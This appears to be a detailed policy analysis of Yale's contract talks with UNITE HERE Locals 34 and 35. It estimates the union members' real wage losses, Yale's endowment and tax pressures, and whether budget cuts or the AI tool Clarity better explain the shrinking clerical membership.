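The pool is much older than the 2022 agreement and does not depend on the part that expires. The 90 days' notice also appears to come from the older rules. It is less clear whether workers in their early fifties would keep their right to stay in the pool until 55. The agreement lists this right separately and gives it no end date, which suggests that it continues, but Yale could argue that a return to the older rules cancels it.

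The clerk in the example would lose little, since she would already be in the pool and her fifteen months come from the older contract. A colleague with three years' service would be at greater risk, because the extensions for newer staff apply only during the term of the expiring part, which has no rule for someone who is partway through an extension when the term ends.

Anyone who received a layoff notice after 18 October 2026, four days after the march, would still be in their 90-day notice period when the transfer stages lapsed. The checklist, including its written question about whether technology had replaced the worker, would lapse at the same time.

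## Whether pay has kept up with inflation and what Yale can afford

A Yale clerical worker who has received only the general raises since January 2022 can now buy about 8 percent less with an hour's pay. A newer colleague who also moved up a pay step every year has roughly kept up with inflation. Restoring the lost buying power for both unions would cost Yale around $35 million a year. That is small compared with its endowment, but Yale would have to pay it from a budget that also has to cover a much larger federal tax bill as of July 2026.

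### The economic demands

Neither side appears to have published a figure for pay. In its notice for the April 2026 march, the Connecticut AFL-CIO called for a raise that "makes up for what they lost since the end of their last contract", which means counting losses from January 2022. In September 2025, the unions' spokesman, Ian Dunn, told the Yale Daily News it was time to "take control of inflation from the past six years", which means counting from about 2019. The earlier start makes the claim much larger because it includes 2021, when prices rose sharply.

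Yale has said very little about pay in public. That September, Joe Sarno, its head of union management relations, said the university hoped for a "productive process that results in a fair contract". Without an offer to compare, outsiders cannot tell how far apart the two sides are.

The unions also want benefits that keep up with what CT People Before Profits called the "skyrocketing cost of living". Wages keep up if they rise as fast as prices, but the demand is less clear for benefits. It could mean that fixed-dollar payments would rise with prices, or that employees' own contributions would rise no faster than their pay. The unions have not said which they want.

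The retirement bonus in the 2022 agreement shows how inflation erodes fixed amounts. Yale offered staff aged 60 or older with at least 25 years of service $1,500 for each full year they had worked. It opened the offer for sixty days in late 2021 and again in April and May 2026, at the same rate. Someone with thirty years of service got $45,000 either time, but that bought roughly 15 percent less in 2026.

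Health premiums are a smaller matter. The 2027 increase for family coverage in Yale Health is $156 a year, about 0.3 percent of a typical clerical salary. Charges for treatment and medicines could be larger, but the unions' most specific health demand is for shorter waits.

Retirement benefits depend mainly on wages. Since January 2022, new employees have chosen between a pension, which pays an income for life, and a retirement account, whose value depends on contributions and investment returns. New members of Local 34 get the pension unless they choose the account within 90 days. New members of Local 35 get the account unless they choose the pension within 30 days. Yale contributes 5 percent of salary to the account and matches employee contributions up to another 5 percent. It contributes at a higher rate on earnings above the Social Security limit. For a clerk who earns $54,000 and contributes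 5 percent, Yale puts in about $5,400 a year.

According to Locals 34 and 35, the pension formula in the 2002–09 contract gave 1.5 percent of salary per year of service on the first slice of pay and slightly less on higher slices. The slices widen in line with the two unions' general raises, which keeps the pension from shrinking relative to pay but doesn't protect it if pay falls behind prices. A clerk with 25 years' service and a salary entirely within the first slice would get a pension of 37.5 percent of that salary. If her salary is $4,500 lower than it would have been had it kept up with inflation, her pension is about $1,700 a year lower for life.

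### A grade C clerk since January 2022

Minimum pay for grade C, the middle of Local 34's five grades (A to E), was $25.17 an hour when the contract took effect on 23 January 2022, according to the 2022 agreement's wage chart. Four general raises increased it by 9.9 percent, to $27.65, by January 2026.

Newer staff also get yearly steps, each worth 2 percent of the grade's minimum. A clerk who started at the grade C minimum in January 2022 and moved up once a year would have gained four steps by January 2026, worth 55 cents each. Her pay would then be $29.85 an hour, 18.6 percent more than when she started.

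The Bureau of Labor Statistics' consumer price index, the standard American measure of inflation, rose from 281.1 in January 2022 to 324.8 in September 2025. The last row of the table assumes prices rose another 3 percent over the following year. Dividing each wage by the ratio of the index at the time to its January 2022 level gives the wage in January 2022 dollars.

| Date | Price index | Pay without steps | In 2022 dollars | Pay with steps | In 2022 dollars |
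|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | 281.1 | $25.17 | $25.17 | $25.17 | $25.17 |
| January 2023 | 299.2 | $25.74 | $24.19 | $26.25 | $24.67 |
| January 2024 | 308.4 | $26.32 | $23.99 | $27.38 | $24.96 |
| January 2025 | 317.7 | $26.98 | $23.88 | $28.60 | $25.31 |
| Late 2026 | 334.5 (assumed) | $27.65 | $23.24 | $29.85 | $25.09 |

Without steps, the clerk has lost $1.93 an hour in 2022 dollars, or 7.7 percent. To buy what she could in January 2022, she would need $29.95 an hour, a raise of 8.3 percent, or about $4,500 a year at 37.5 hours a week. These figures assume that prices rose by 3 percent in 2026, but a different rate changes the result only a little. Her loss is just under 7 percent if prices rose by 2 percent, and a little over 9 percent if they rose by 5 percent.

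More than half of the loss came in the first year, when prices rose 6.4 percent and pay rose 2.25 percent. Later raises were closer to inflation but never made up for the loss.

With step raises included, the same clerk earns eight cents an hour less after inflation than she did at the start. If her steps fall later in the year, she may have had a fifth step by now, which would put her slightly ahead. Yale could fairly say that pay has kept up with inflation for workers like her.

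But steps are meant to reward experience. After nearly five years in the job she earns, in real terms, what Yale paid a beginner in 2022, and a beginner hired today earns 7.7 percent less than she did then. Steps also do little to raise the union's average pay if experienced people keep leaving and new staff start at the bottom. "We Can't Keep Up" is accurate for workers long past their last step. Raven Turquoise-Moon, who complained about rents at the 2025 rally and had nineteen years at Yale, was probably one of them.

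The top of the scale did even worse. The grade C maximum rose only 5.6 percent, from $32.82 to $34.65. The agreement also has separate "transitional maximums", calculated by a method carried over from 2017, which may let some long-serving staff earn more than the ordinary maximum. If so, their loss would be closer to that of the clerk without steps.

The gap is wider over the longer period Dunn considers. The earlier grade C minimum of $24.62 probably dated from January 2021, given the yearly pattern of raises. On the same assumption for 2026, prices have risen by about 28 percent since then, while the minimum has risen by 12.3 percent. Catching up would take a raise of about 14 percent rather than 8.

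Local 35's general raises were a little higher, at 2.75 percent in each of the first two years and 2.5 percent after that. The full rate in its grade 3 rose from $26.51 to $29.34 between January 2022 and January 2026, a loss of about 7 percent after inflation. New hires start at 85 percent of the full rate and get yearly service increases towards it, so pay for some of them has also roughly kept up with prices.

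### Why the contract fell behind

The raises agreed in 2021 were ordinary for a period of low inflation. The previous contract gave Local 34 raises of 12 percent over five years, according to the New Haven Independent's *Yale Workers Approve 5‑Year Pact*. Prices rose by less than 8 percent in the first four of those years, so the deal must have looked reasonable until 2021, when prices rose by another 7.5 percent. The negotiators then set the next five years of raises at about the level in the previous contract.

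Yale has been more generous in the past. The 2002–09 contract gave Local 34 general raises of 4 or 5 percent every year. Locals 34 and 35 calculated that pay would rise by 43.5 percent over the contract even for someone already at the top of the scale, and by more than 60 percent for someone who received every step. Consumer prices rose by 22 percent between January 2002 and January 2010. The contract followed a strike, and it delayed half of each raise from 2006 onwards by six months.

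A cost-of-living adjustment is meant to protect workers when inflation is higher than negotiators expected. Local 34 already had one, and the 2022 agreement extended it to Local 35. The agreement uses the formula in Local 34's earlier contract without restating it. Such formulas often pay nothing until yearly inflation passes a threshold, and may then cover only the excess. With a threshold of 4.5 percent, for example, the 6.4 percent inflation in the contract's first year would have produced an adjustment of at most 1.9 percent. There would have been no adjustment in the next two years, when inflation was lower.

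The figures in the table come from the chart of scheduled rates, which would not include an adjustment made after the parties signed. A full adjustment for 2022 would have removed much of the clerk's loss. The unions insist that wages have fallen behind, which suggests that any payment was small or that none was made. Yale could show which by publishing its current rates. In the next contract, the formula for inflation adjustments may matter as much as the size of the raises. A clause that matched inflation from the first percentage point would protect workers if prices rose as they did in 2022, but Yale would bear the risk of high inflation.

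### Rents in New Haven

The national price index weights housing by its share of an average household's budget, and many renters in New Haven spend a larger share than that. Turquoise-Moon described rent increases of "300, 500, 800 dollars", presumably a month, according to the Yale Daily News. The grade C clerk's four general raises added about $4,800 a year before tax. A rent increase of $300 a month would use $3,600 of that, and an increase of $500 a month, or $6,000 a year, would exceed it. With steps included, the clerk earns an extra $9,100 a year, which is still less than the $9,600 a year that an increase of $800 a month would cost.

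The average one-bedroom apartment in New Haven cost more than $2,000 a month in September 2024, according to Apartments.com listings cited by Connecticut Public (2024). That is 47 percent of the gross monthly pay of a clerk on the grade C minimum at the time, and 59 percent for someone on the grade A minimum. A common American rule of thumb is to spend no more than 30 percent of gross income on rent. Listings show what a new tenant would pay, and someone who shares or has stayed in the same apartment for years may pay much less.

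Another local estimate supports this. CT by the Numbers' *4 in 10 Households in Greater New Haven are Struggling* estimated that an index of six essentials in Connecticut, including housing, child care and food, had risen 18.2 percent over roughly three years from 2021, faster than general inflation. The figure is partly a projection and comes from a campaign on behalf of low-income households, but it helps to explain why the unions list child care among their demands.

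The unions and their allies see Yale's wages as connected to rents, which Yale does not set. At a July 2025 rally, they argued that low pay and unaffordable housing were squeezing families while big institutions grew richer, Yale Daily News (2025) reported. One speaker, Tyisha Walker-Myers, was chief steward of Local 35 and president of the Board of Alders, the city's legislature.

### Yale's endowment and budget

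The Connecticut AFL-CIO describes Yale as "sitting on over $44 billion". The endowment was worth about that much in June 2025, after returning 11.1 percent over the year. It supplied a third of Yale's operating revenue, according to Chief Investment Officer's *Yale Endowment Returns 11.1% in Fiscal 2025, Tempered by Buyouts, Real Estate*. That is roughly $2 billion a year out of about $6 billion. Another $1.7 billion comes from medical services, and most of the rest comes from research grants and students.

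An endowment is a collection of investments meant to support a university permanently. Yale's consists of thousands of separate funds, and donors gave many of them for a particular purpose, such as a professorship or scholarships. Yale cannot legally use a gift for scholarships to raise a receptionist's pay. Much of the money is also invested in private companies and property, which take time to sell.

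Harvard had this problem in the year to June 2026. Its endowment returned 27.1 percent and it ran an operating surplus of $100 million, but the unrestricted funds that pay for general operations had a deficit of $78.7 million (Blonigen and Lee, 2026, *Harvard Endowment Soars to $68 Billion After 27 Percent Return*). Restricted funds can still help Yale pay wages, though, because a donor's fund that pays for a professorship Yale would have paid for anyway frees other money.

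Yale also limits how quickly investment gains reach its budget. Each year it spends 80 percent of the previous year's amount from the endowment plus 20 percent of a target, which is 5.25 percent of the endowment's value at an earlier date. The formula also adjusts for inflation. If the endowment gains an extra $1 billion, the budget gets about $10.5 million more in the first year the gain is counted, rising towards $52.5 million a year if the gain lasts. When markets fall, the rule makes cuts gradual too, which protects both staff and programmes.

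In July 2026 Yale's budget began to reflect both the endowment's strong 2025 return and a higher federal tax. The richest private universities had paid 1.4 percent of their net investment income since 2017. In July 2025 Congress raised the top rate to 8 percent for universities with more than $2 million of endowment per student. Yale has nearly $3 million per student, so the new rate applied to it from 1 July 2026. Yale estimated the first year's bill at about $280 million. At 8 percent, that implies taxable income of $3.5 billion, on which Yale would have owed about $49 million at the old rate. The increase of some $230 million is more than a tenth of the endowment's annual contribution to the budget.

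Research money has become less certain too. Federal grants cover the direct costs of a project, including the wages of some technical staff, and add a percentage for overheads such as buildings and administration. Yale's negotiated rate was 67.5 percent, so a grant with $1 million in direct costs could bring in another $675,000. In February 2025 the National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of American medical research, tried to cap the rate at 15 percent, which would have cut the $675,000 to $150,000. Courts blocked the cap, so Yale has not lost this money, but it has to plan for the risk. It has already lost money from individual grants that the government cancelled.

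In response, Yale restricted hiring and told departments in 2025 to cut non-salary spending by 5 percent. The unions' allies say Yale has also reduced graduate enrolment and stopped providing summer storage for low-income students.

### The unions' reply on austerity

The Connecticut AFL-CIO says Yale has cut its workforce in the past "while their endowment continued to grow". Figures for the past decade support the claim about the endowment. *Chief Investment Officer* reported that Yale spent $15.3 billion from the endowment in the ten years to June 2025, equal to 60 percent of its value at the start. The starting value was therefore about $25.5 billion. After that spending, and with the help of new gifts, the endowment had still grown to about $44 billion, an increase of more than a quarter after inflation.

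In the years when wages fell behind inflation, the endowment did too. It returned 0.8 percent in fiscal 2022, 1.8 percent in 2023 and 5.6 percent in 2024, a total of 8.4 percent, while prices rose by nearly 16 percent. Yale was also withdrawing money to spend throughout this period. The endowment had begun to recover before the present talks started.

In a statement quoted by CT People Before Profits, the union said that the endowment "gains millions every day". At its ten-year average return of 9.4 percent a year, the $44 billion endowment earns more than $11 million a day. Yale spends more than $5 million a day from it, so the union's figure fairly describes the endowment's income but not what is left after spending.

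Yale's endowment probably did better in fiscal 2026. Stanford's returned 31.7 percent that year and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's 10.3 percent, according to Institutional Investor's *Elite Universities Boast Double-Digit Returns, But the Gains Aren’t Spread Equally*. Even at MIT's rate, Yale would have earned about $4.5 billion before spending. Under the smoothing rule, very little of that would reach the budget before the new contract begins.

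### The cost of one percentage point

Yale does not publish its payroll for the two unions' members, but the wage charts allow an estimate. If all 3,933 members of UNITE HERE Local 34 work full time and earn $31.15 an hour, halfway between the minimum and maximum of grade C, their pay comes to $239 million a year.

Local 35's size is less certain. The Yale Daily News reported nearly 1,400 members in 2021, while totals that the New Haven Independent attributed to Bob Proto imply about 1,880. If they all worked 40 hours a week at $31.66 an hour, the full rate for grade 5, they would earn between $92 million and $124 million a year. The combined payroll would then be $331 million to $363 million.

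One percent of this is $3.3 million to $3.6 million. Higher payroll taxes and retirement contributions might add a fifth, so an extra percentage point for both unions would cost Yale about $4 million a year. This estimate doesn't account for part-time staff, who would lower it, or overtime, which would raise it.

Four million dollars is less than a tenth of 1 percent of Yale's operating budget. Giving both unions the 8.3 percent raise that would restore the grade C clerk's buying power would cost $33 million to $36 million a year. That is close to the $30 million a year Yale committed to AI, although the AI programme lasts five years and a raise is permanent. The 14 percent raise needed to catch up with inflation since January 2021 would cost $55 million to $61 million a year.

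These raises would only make up for past losses. Each further year of 3 percent inflation would require about $12 million more to keep pay level with prices, on top of the raise already given. To fund each percentage point of a permanent raise from the endowment, at its target spending rate of 5.25 percent, Yale would have to set aside about $80 million in unrestricted money. Non-union staff would probably expect similar raises, and if faculty and managers are counted, Yale employs far more of them than the estimate covers.

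Yale can afford to restore its union members' buying power without endangering the university. The new tax makes that harder, since it will cost Yale roughly eight times as much each year as the 8.3 percent raise would. To fund the raise, Yale would have to give up something else or draw more from the endowment than its rule allows. The two sides are bargaining over how much Yale should give up, and a published offer would show how much it is willing to give up.

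## Whether AI or budget cuts explain the smaller clerical workforce

UNITE HERE Local 34 had 4,112 members in April 2025 and 3,933 by its 2026 report, a fall of 179, or 4.4 percent. Yale's budget cuts explain the fall better than AI does. Their timing roughly fits, they restricted hiring directly, and they were probably deep enough to account for the whole fall. AI may have added to the losses or influenced which jobs went unfilled, but Yale holds most of the records that could show how much.

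### What the membership figures count

Deminne reports that membership in UNITE HERE Local 34 climbed for years before reaching 4,112. The union says membership has since "started to shrink fast in the last year".

The second count dates from no later than mid-October 2026, when Deminne wrote about the report, and probably no earlier than the end of 2025, because the report includes Dana Greene's account of team meetings after her October 2025 training session. The union therefore lost its 179 members over a period of eight to eighteen months. Eighteen is more likely, since a union would normally put its current membership in a new report.

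Local 34's membership can fall without Yale cutting jobs. If an assistant leaves in September and her replacement starts in January, an October count of members misses a job that still exists. Membership also falls if Yale turns a clerical post into a managerial one, which moves the work out of the bargaining unit but leaves Yale with as many employees as before.

Layoffs may barely show in the figures so far. A long-serving clerk who received notice in spring 2026 could still be in the Interim Employment Pool in 2027, on full pay and probably still counted by the union. The union is therefore probably right that most of the decline comes from Yale not replacing people who quit or retired.

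The figure of 179 also doesn't account for the end of membership growth. If membership had kept growing by even 1 percent a year, it would have reached about 4,170 by October 2026, and the gap would be about 240.

It is unclear how many of the losses fell in each job. The groups Deminne listed as most affected could be those that lost the most workers or those whose work AI changed the most. If the numbers of clinical receptionists and research assistants have fallen as fast as the number of administrative assistants, AI is a less likely cause, because a chatbot can do less of the work of receptionists and research assistants.

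### How many empty posts make a fall of 179

Some members leave every year, and the union shrinks when Yale doesn't replace them all. How many leave in a normal year is unclear, so the table assumes three rates of turnover. It starts from 4,112 members and assumes the decline took eighteen months. The last column shows how many jobs would become vacant in any 90 days, the length of Yale's hiring pause in the summer of 2025.

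| Assumed yearly turnover | Departures in 18 months | Share of departures not replaced | Posts falling vacant in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 370 | 48% | 61 |
| 10% | 617 | 29% | 101 |
| 15% | 925 | 19% | 152 |

At 10 percent turnover, Yale would have filled about seven in ten vacancies. If some departments delayed hiring and others gave up a post when someone retired, that would be enough to produce this result without any plan to automate an office.

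At the same turnover, the hiring pause alone could have left about 100 posts empty, more than half of the total fall. Whether it still explains the fall depends on when the union counted its members, and that date is missing. If the union counted them in the winter of 2025–26, Yale may simply not have filled many of the posts yet. If it counted them in October 2026, a year after the pause ended, Yale had had plenty of time to catch up, and most of the posts were empty because someone had decided not to fill them.

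### Yale's hiring restrictions and staff cuts

Yale first warned of tighter budgets before the fight over the endowment tax. In a budget update on 12 December 2024, the university said that spending in the 2026 fiscal year would "be far more constrained" and blamed low endowment returns and the wider economy, according to the Yale Daily News (2025). In early March 2025, three senior officials sent an email about the threat of federal cuts. They asked heads of schools and units to review their job searches and consider whether "these roles are necessary for executing essential activities given the current environment".

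The restrictions became much tighter on 30 June, when Yale stopped hiring for 90 days. CPA Practice Advisor's *Yale Prepares for Cost-Cutting Due to Trump Tax Bill* reported that the pause applied to "new, replacement, casual, and temporary positions". Because it covered replacements as well as new posts, every resignation that summer made the workforce smaller, at least for a time.

The pause ended on 30 September, and hiring resumed gradually. Scott Strobel, Yale's provost, expected the backlog to take several months to clear. He told staff that "each vacancy represents a potential cost-saving opportunity", according to CIO's *Endowment Tax Increase Will Have ‘Significant Impact’ on Yale Finances*. The reason he gave for saving money through attrition was the endowment tax, which he expected to cost about $300 million a year. His statement is the best evidence for the budget explanation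 because he was the official responsible for the budget and was discussing the kind of vacancy that Local 34 complains about.

Retirement offers opened more vacancies. Managerial and professional staff could leave between February and April 2026 with two weeks' pay for each year of service, up to forty weeks' pay, and a health care subsidy. They had to be at least 55 with an age and length of service that added up to 75, or at least 65 with five years at Yale (Adams 2025, *Yale Announces Cost-Saving Measures in Response to Endowment Tax Hike*). Local 34's members had a separate retirement bonus under the 2022 agreement, and that offer reopened in April and May 2026. Yale had agreed to the bonus before ChatGPT existed and before Congress raised the endowment tax. The bonus may still have reduced the union's membership in the summer of 2026, when AI and budget cuts were both plausible reasons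 not to replace the people who took it.

By December 2025, Yale officials had written that "several units may need to meet their budget targets by reducing their workforce", according to the Yale Alumni Magazine's *Campus Clips*. The officials hoped to do this mostly through attrition but did not rule out layoffs.

Yale College dean Pericles Lewis told the Yale Daily News in February 2026 that staffing at the college, the undergraduate part of the university, would fall by roughly 7.5 percent. The college had to cut its $80 million operating budget by the same percentage, and Lewis said the "only way" to do so was to employ fewer people, according to a passage reprinted in UCLA Faculty Association's *Straws in the Wind* (2026). Career Ahead Online's *Yale College cuts workforce amid financial challenges* reported that the reduction would come through attrition rather than widespread layoffs,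 but this careers website is a weaker source than the dean.

A 7.5 percent cut across Local 34 would remove about 308 members, far more than the 179 it has lost. Yale College employs only some of the university's clerical staff, and other units may have to make smaller cuts. But a cut a little over half that size would be enough to produce the whole fall in membership, even if AI had no effect.

Cancelled research grants are a weaker explanation than the tax. Higher Ed Dive reported that Yale's income from grants and contracts rose by nearly 7 percent, to $1.3 billion, in the year to June 2025. That period included the first months of the decline in clerical staff. Individual laboratories may still have lost money and let research assistants go, and total grant income could have fallen the following year.

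Yale also reported a surplus for that year, so the cuts began before the money ran short. The union can fairly ask whether Yale needed to make them so early, but their timing does not make AI a more likely cause.

Yale has shrunk its staff in this way before. During the financial crisis that began in 2008, it planned to cut spending on non-faculty staff pay and benefits by 5 percent through attrition, according to Harvard Magazine's *Yale Estimates 25 Percent Endowment Decline, Phases Budget Cuts*. The Yale Daily News reported soon afterwards that Yale would cut about 600 staff jobs, and administrators who had expected hardly any layoffs no longer ruled them out. That cut was slightly deeper than Local 34's present loss and came more than a decade before Yale's staff had chatbots.

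Other rich universities have also cut staff. Brown announced in September 2025 that it would lay off 48 employees and abolish 55 unfilled positions (Carr, 2025, *University to lay off 48 employees, eliminate 55 unfilled positions*). Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences began notifying staff in July 2026 that it would change or eliminate their jobs (Harvard Magazine, 2026, *FAS Restructuring Layoffs Begin*). Federal policy put Yale, Brown and Harvard under financial pressure at about the same time, which makes the budget explanation more plausible. But all three also had access to similar AI tools, so the comparison doesn't rule out AI as a cause.

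### Clarity's timing

The chatbot Clarity came out in late 2024, within weeks of Yale's first budget warning. The two possible causes have therefore overlapped for nearly all the time that Yale's clerical staff have had the chatbot.

The first few months of 2025 come closest to separating the effect of AI from that of budget cuts. The Clarity chatbot was available, and Yale had not yet stopped hiring. Local 34's membership was still at its peak in April and fell after Yale restricted hiring. If the chatbot's release had been enough to shrink the workforce, some sign of it might have appeared by April.

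But four or five months is a short period to judge by. Managers had to learn what Clarity could do before they could rely on it to do a missing colleague's work, and Yale ran its campaign to promote AI in 2025. Tamera Sternberger says her managers took over her writing that autumn. Any effect on hiring would probably come later still, because managers decide whether to replace someone only when that person leaves. AI would then begin to reduce the workforce in late 2025 or 2026, which fits the union's statement that the decline was fastest "in the last year".

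Both explanations therefore predict a decline after the spring of 2025. The budget explanation also accounts for the start of the decline, and a written policy supports it. For AI alone to explain the decline, managers would have had to leave posts empty because of Clarity while ignoring the provost's instructions to treat vacancies as savings.

The decline will probably continue whichever explanation is right, because Yale asked its units to make their reductions over three years starting in July 2026. A further fall in Local 34's membership in 2027 would not by itself support the union's account of AI, because Yale had already planned for a smaller staff.

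### How AI and a budget cut can act together

If one of an office's five assistants resigned, not replacing her would save about $73,000 a year. That figure is the average wage assumed for the payroll estimate, plus a fifth for payroll taxes and retirement contributions. Covering her 37.5 hours of weekly work would take each of the four remaining assistants more than nine extra hours a week, so the manager would probably ask for permission to hire a replacement.

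If AI saves each assistant four hours a week, the extra load drops to a little over five hours, and the manager may decide that the office can cope. Without a budget target, she would still have hired someone, because an understaffed office is unpleasant to run and she would have had the money. The post stays empty only because of both the budget cut and AI, so it makes no sense to ask what percentage of the vacancy each caused.

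AI could also affect which posts stay empty without changing how many do. Suppose a department has to leave three of its next ten vacancies unfilled. Its head will choose the jobs that colleagues can most easily cover, and with Clarity available, those may be the ones that consist mostly of writing and looking things up. Limits on AI would then protect those jobs, but the department would have to leave others empty instead.

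The effect on the union would last longer if AI took over the work permanently. Local 34's membership grew for years after the cuts of the financial crisis, which suggests that Yale restored many of the lost posts once it had money, or created others. If managers have rebuilt their offices around AI by the time the current cuts end, they may not ask for the lost posts back. A temporary shortage of money would then have caused the vacancies, but AI would be the reason they were never filled. That would be hard to detect before the three-year round of cuts ends in 2029.

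AI spending also adds to the pressure on the budget. Yale committed an average of $30 million a year to AI, which would pay for about 410 clerical jobs at the same average cost. But the tax will cost about ten times as much, so AI spending is at most a small part of the reason for the cuts.

Both sides also have reasons to prefer their own account. Local 34 has a technology clause to enforce and wants a stronger one, so it benefits if AI is the cause. Yale avoids an argument about its AI programme if the cause is entirely a tax that it did not choose. Businesses often have the opposite incentive. Fortune's *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn't showing it* discussed "AI-washing", in which companies credit AI for layoffs that they would have made anyway. Amazon, by contrast, attributed its more than 30,000 job cuts between October 2025 and early 2026 to reducing bureaucracy. An employer's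 stated reason is weak evidence for or against AI as the cause.

### Records that would separate the two causes

The most useful figure would be the refill rate, the share of departing workers Yale replaces within a fixed time, such as six months. The time limit separates a slow search from a decision not to hire. Yale's personnel records should show when each person left and when each successor started.

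One could compare clerical jobs that AI can largely do with those it cannot, in departments with similar budget targets. Suppose Yale used to refill 90 percent of vacancies in both groups, but now refills 75 percent of the jobs that need someone at a front desk or in a laboratory and 60 percent of the jobs that consist mainly of writing. The 15-point drop shared by both groups would probably be due to the budget. The further 15-point drop among writing jobs would suggest an effect of AI, or of some other change that affected those jobs more.

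This test works only if the departments being compared have similar budget targets. Yale College depends heavily on the endowment, while the medical practice earns money from patients. If clerical jobs disappeared faster in the college than in the clinics, the endowment tax could explain the difference even if the college's staff also used AI more. A fall in billing and registration jobs at a clinic with growing income would be better evidence of automation, although the software responsible might not be a chatbot.

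Comparing departments by how much they use AI has a different problem, because vacancies may increase AI use. If understaffing commonly drives people to Clarity, as one member told the October rally, the offices with the most vacancies will use AI the most, even where AI caused none of the vacancies. The comparison therefore needs figures on AI use from before the posts became vacant.

Local 34 may already have data that would help separate the effects of AI from those of budget cuts. In March 2025, a month before its membership peaked, the union surveyed members about whether their departments used AI or automation. If it recorded each person's department, it could compare departments that reportedly used these tools with those that didn't, and see which group had lost more people by October 2026. Even with the survey's weaknesses, this comparison would be more informative than the total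 of 179, and the union could make it without Yale's cooperation.

The union could also publish the number of people who joined and left each month, by job title. A hiring freeze would show up as a sudden drop in new members across all jobs in the summer of 2025. Passive automation would look more like a gradual decline in new members in particular jobs, continuing after the freeze ended.

Comparing Local 34 with staff outside the union would help show whether Yale was cutting office work in general or moving it. Some managerial and professional staff do similar work and faced the same hiring pause. If their numbers held steady while Local 34's fell, clerical work may have moved to managers, as Sternberger says happened with her work. The retirement offer complicates the comparison after February 2026 because it gave older managers an added reason to leave. Local 35 would be a poor comparison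 because its contract requires Yale to replace people who leave.

Since 1 October 2026, Connecticut employers filing the notices that federal law requires before mass layoffs have had to disclose whether AI played a part in the layoffs, according to Nixon Peabody's *Connecticut’s new AI legislation* (2026). An employer that leaves posts empty does not have to file this notice, so Yale could cut hundreds of clerical jobs through attrition without having to disclose whether AI was a reason.

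### Research on AI and office employment

Economists call a job "exposed" to AI when the technology could do, or help with, many of its tasks. The Connecticut Office of the State Comptroller's *December 1 2025 Economic Update* (2025) explains that they usually find white-collar jobs to be among the most exposed. Exposure is a forecast about tasks and is weak evidence of whether an employer will cut jobs.

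A study of actual employment can measure layoffs, hiring or the total number of jobs. Passive automation should reduce hiring first and then slowly reduce the total, possibly without affecting layoffs.

The best-known evidence that AI has had little effect comes from the Budget Lab, a policy research centre at Yale, which published a study by Martha Gimbel, Molly Kinder, Joshua Kendall and Maddie Lee in October 2025. They found no disruption across the American economy since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 that they could tie to AI, according to Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* (2025). The mix of occupations was changing a little faster than in the past, but that change had begun before AI was in wide use. Employment and unemployment were not related to a job's exposure to AI, according to the lab's summary, reproduced in beSpacific's *Evaluating the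 Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025). Fortune reported that an update in early 2026 reached the same broad conclusion.

The lab's researchers tracked the mix of occupations with a dissimilarity index, the percentage of workers who would have to change occupation to restore an earlier mix. The index equals half the sum of the absolute changes in each occupation's share of total employment between two dates.

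An index of this kind would barely change with a loss like Local 34's. Office and administrative jobs make up roughly a tenth of American employment. If they shrank by 4.4 percent everywhere and other occupations grew to make up the difference, the index would rise by less than half a percentage point. Language Log's *AI* (2025) also notes that unemployment does not seem to be one of the categories, so the index describes only people who have jobs. The lab's result is good evidence against a sudden collapse in office work, but much weaker evidence against the slow attrition the union alleges.

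The lab is part of Yale and its conclusion helps the university's case, which is a reason for some care. But it studied the national labour market rather than Yale's own staff, and it released its data for others to check. It also reported some evidence against its conclusion. The jobs of recent graduates had begun to differ from those of slightly older graduates, which the researchers thought could be an early effect of AI or the result of a slowing job market.

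Studies of young workers have found larger effects. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used monthly records from the American payroll company ADP to track employment by age and occupation from late 2022 to mid-2025. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13 percent relative to the least exposed. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such decline.

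To separate the effect of AI from that of budget cuts, which is hard to do with Yale's figures, they compared more and less exposed jobs within the same firm at the same time. A firm that freezes all hiring to save money reduces both, so the comparison excludes the freeze's effect from the 13 percent figure. The method cannot exclude cuts that fall harder on exposed jobs for reasons unrelated to AI, and critics have pointed to the end of the pandemic hiring boom, which hit software companies especially hard. The main result measures total employment in each age group, but since most people in their early twenties have only just started work, a fall in their numbers is probably a fall in hiring.

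Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, studied hiring directly, using résumés and job advertisements covering about 62 million workers at 285,000 American firms. They counted a firm as an adopter of generative AI if it advertised for people to build the technology into its operations. After adoption, junior employment at these firms fell relative to other firms, by somewhat less than a tenth within six quarters, while senior employment did not fall. The drop came from hiring fewer juniors rather than from departures.

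This is the closest match in the research to passive automation, and it shows that the process Local 34 describes is realistic. It is less certain that AI caused the loss of junior posts, because firms that hire AI specialists are often large and technical and may have been cutting those posts for other reasons. Yale might count as an AI adopter by a similar test, since its Development office advertised for someone to help maintain "our AI models".

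In Denmark, by contrast, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found that chatbot use had no measurable effect on earnings or hours, and they could rule out average effects larger than about 1 percent. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, they surveyed 25,000 workers in eleven occupations, including office clerks, at 7,000 workplaces in late 2023 and 2024. They then linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Users saved about 3 percent of their working time.

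The main Danish results cover people who already had jobs. Under passive automation, those people keep their jobs, hours and pay, so an employer could leave vacancies unfilled without affecting the results. The surveys also ended in 2024, and the models behind tools like Clarity have improved greatly since then.

The time savings are still useful for estimating the scale of AI's possible effect. If every member of Local 34 saved 3 percent of the working week and Yale left posts unfilled to match, it would need about 123 fewer people. If only 29 percent of members used AI, the share whose departments had AI or automation in March 2025, the figure would be about 36. To account for the whole reduction of 179, AI would have to save the average member about an hour and forty minutes a week. Current models are well capable of saving that much time. But the savings are spread in small amounts across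 hundreds of offices, so managers could use only some of them to cut whole jobs.

### Applying the research to Yale's clerical staff

Most of this research covers private firms, which can lay people off fairly cheaply. The pool makes layoffs expensive at Yale, so if AI reduces the university's need for clerical work, the cuts should come through reduced hiring even more than they do elsewhere. Studies that look only for layoffs are a poor guide to AI's effect at Yale.

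The Danish and American results are also more compatible at Yale than they first seem. An assistant who has worked there for fifteen years may see no change in her pay or hours, while a 23-year-old who would once have joined her office finds no vacancy. Union members would notice a heavier workload long before anyone lost a job.

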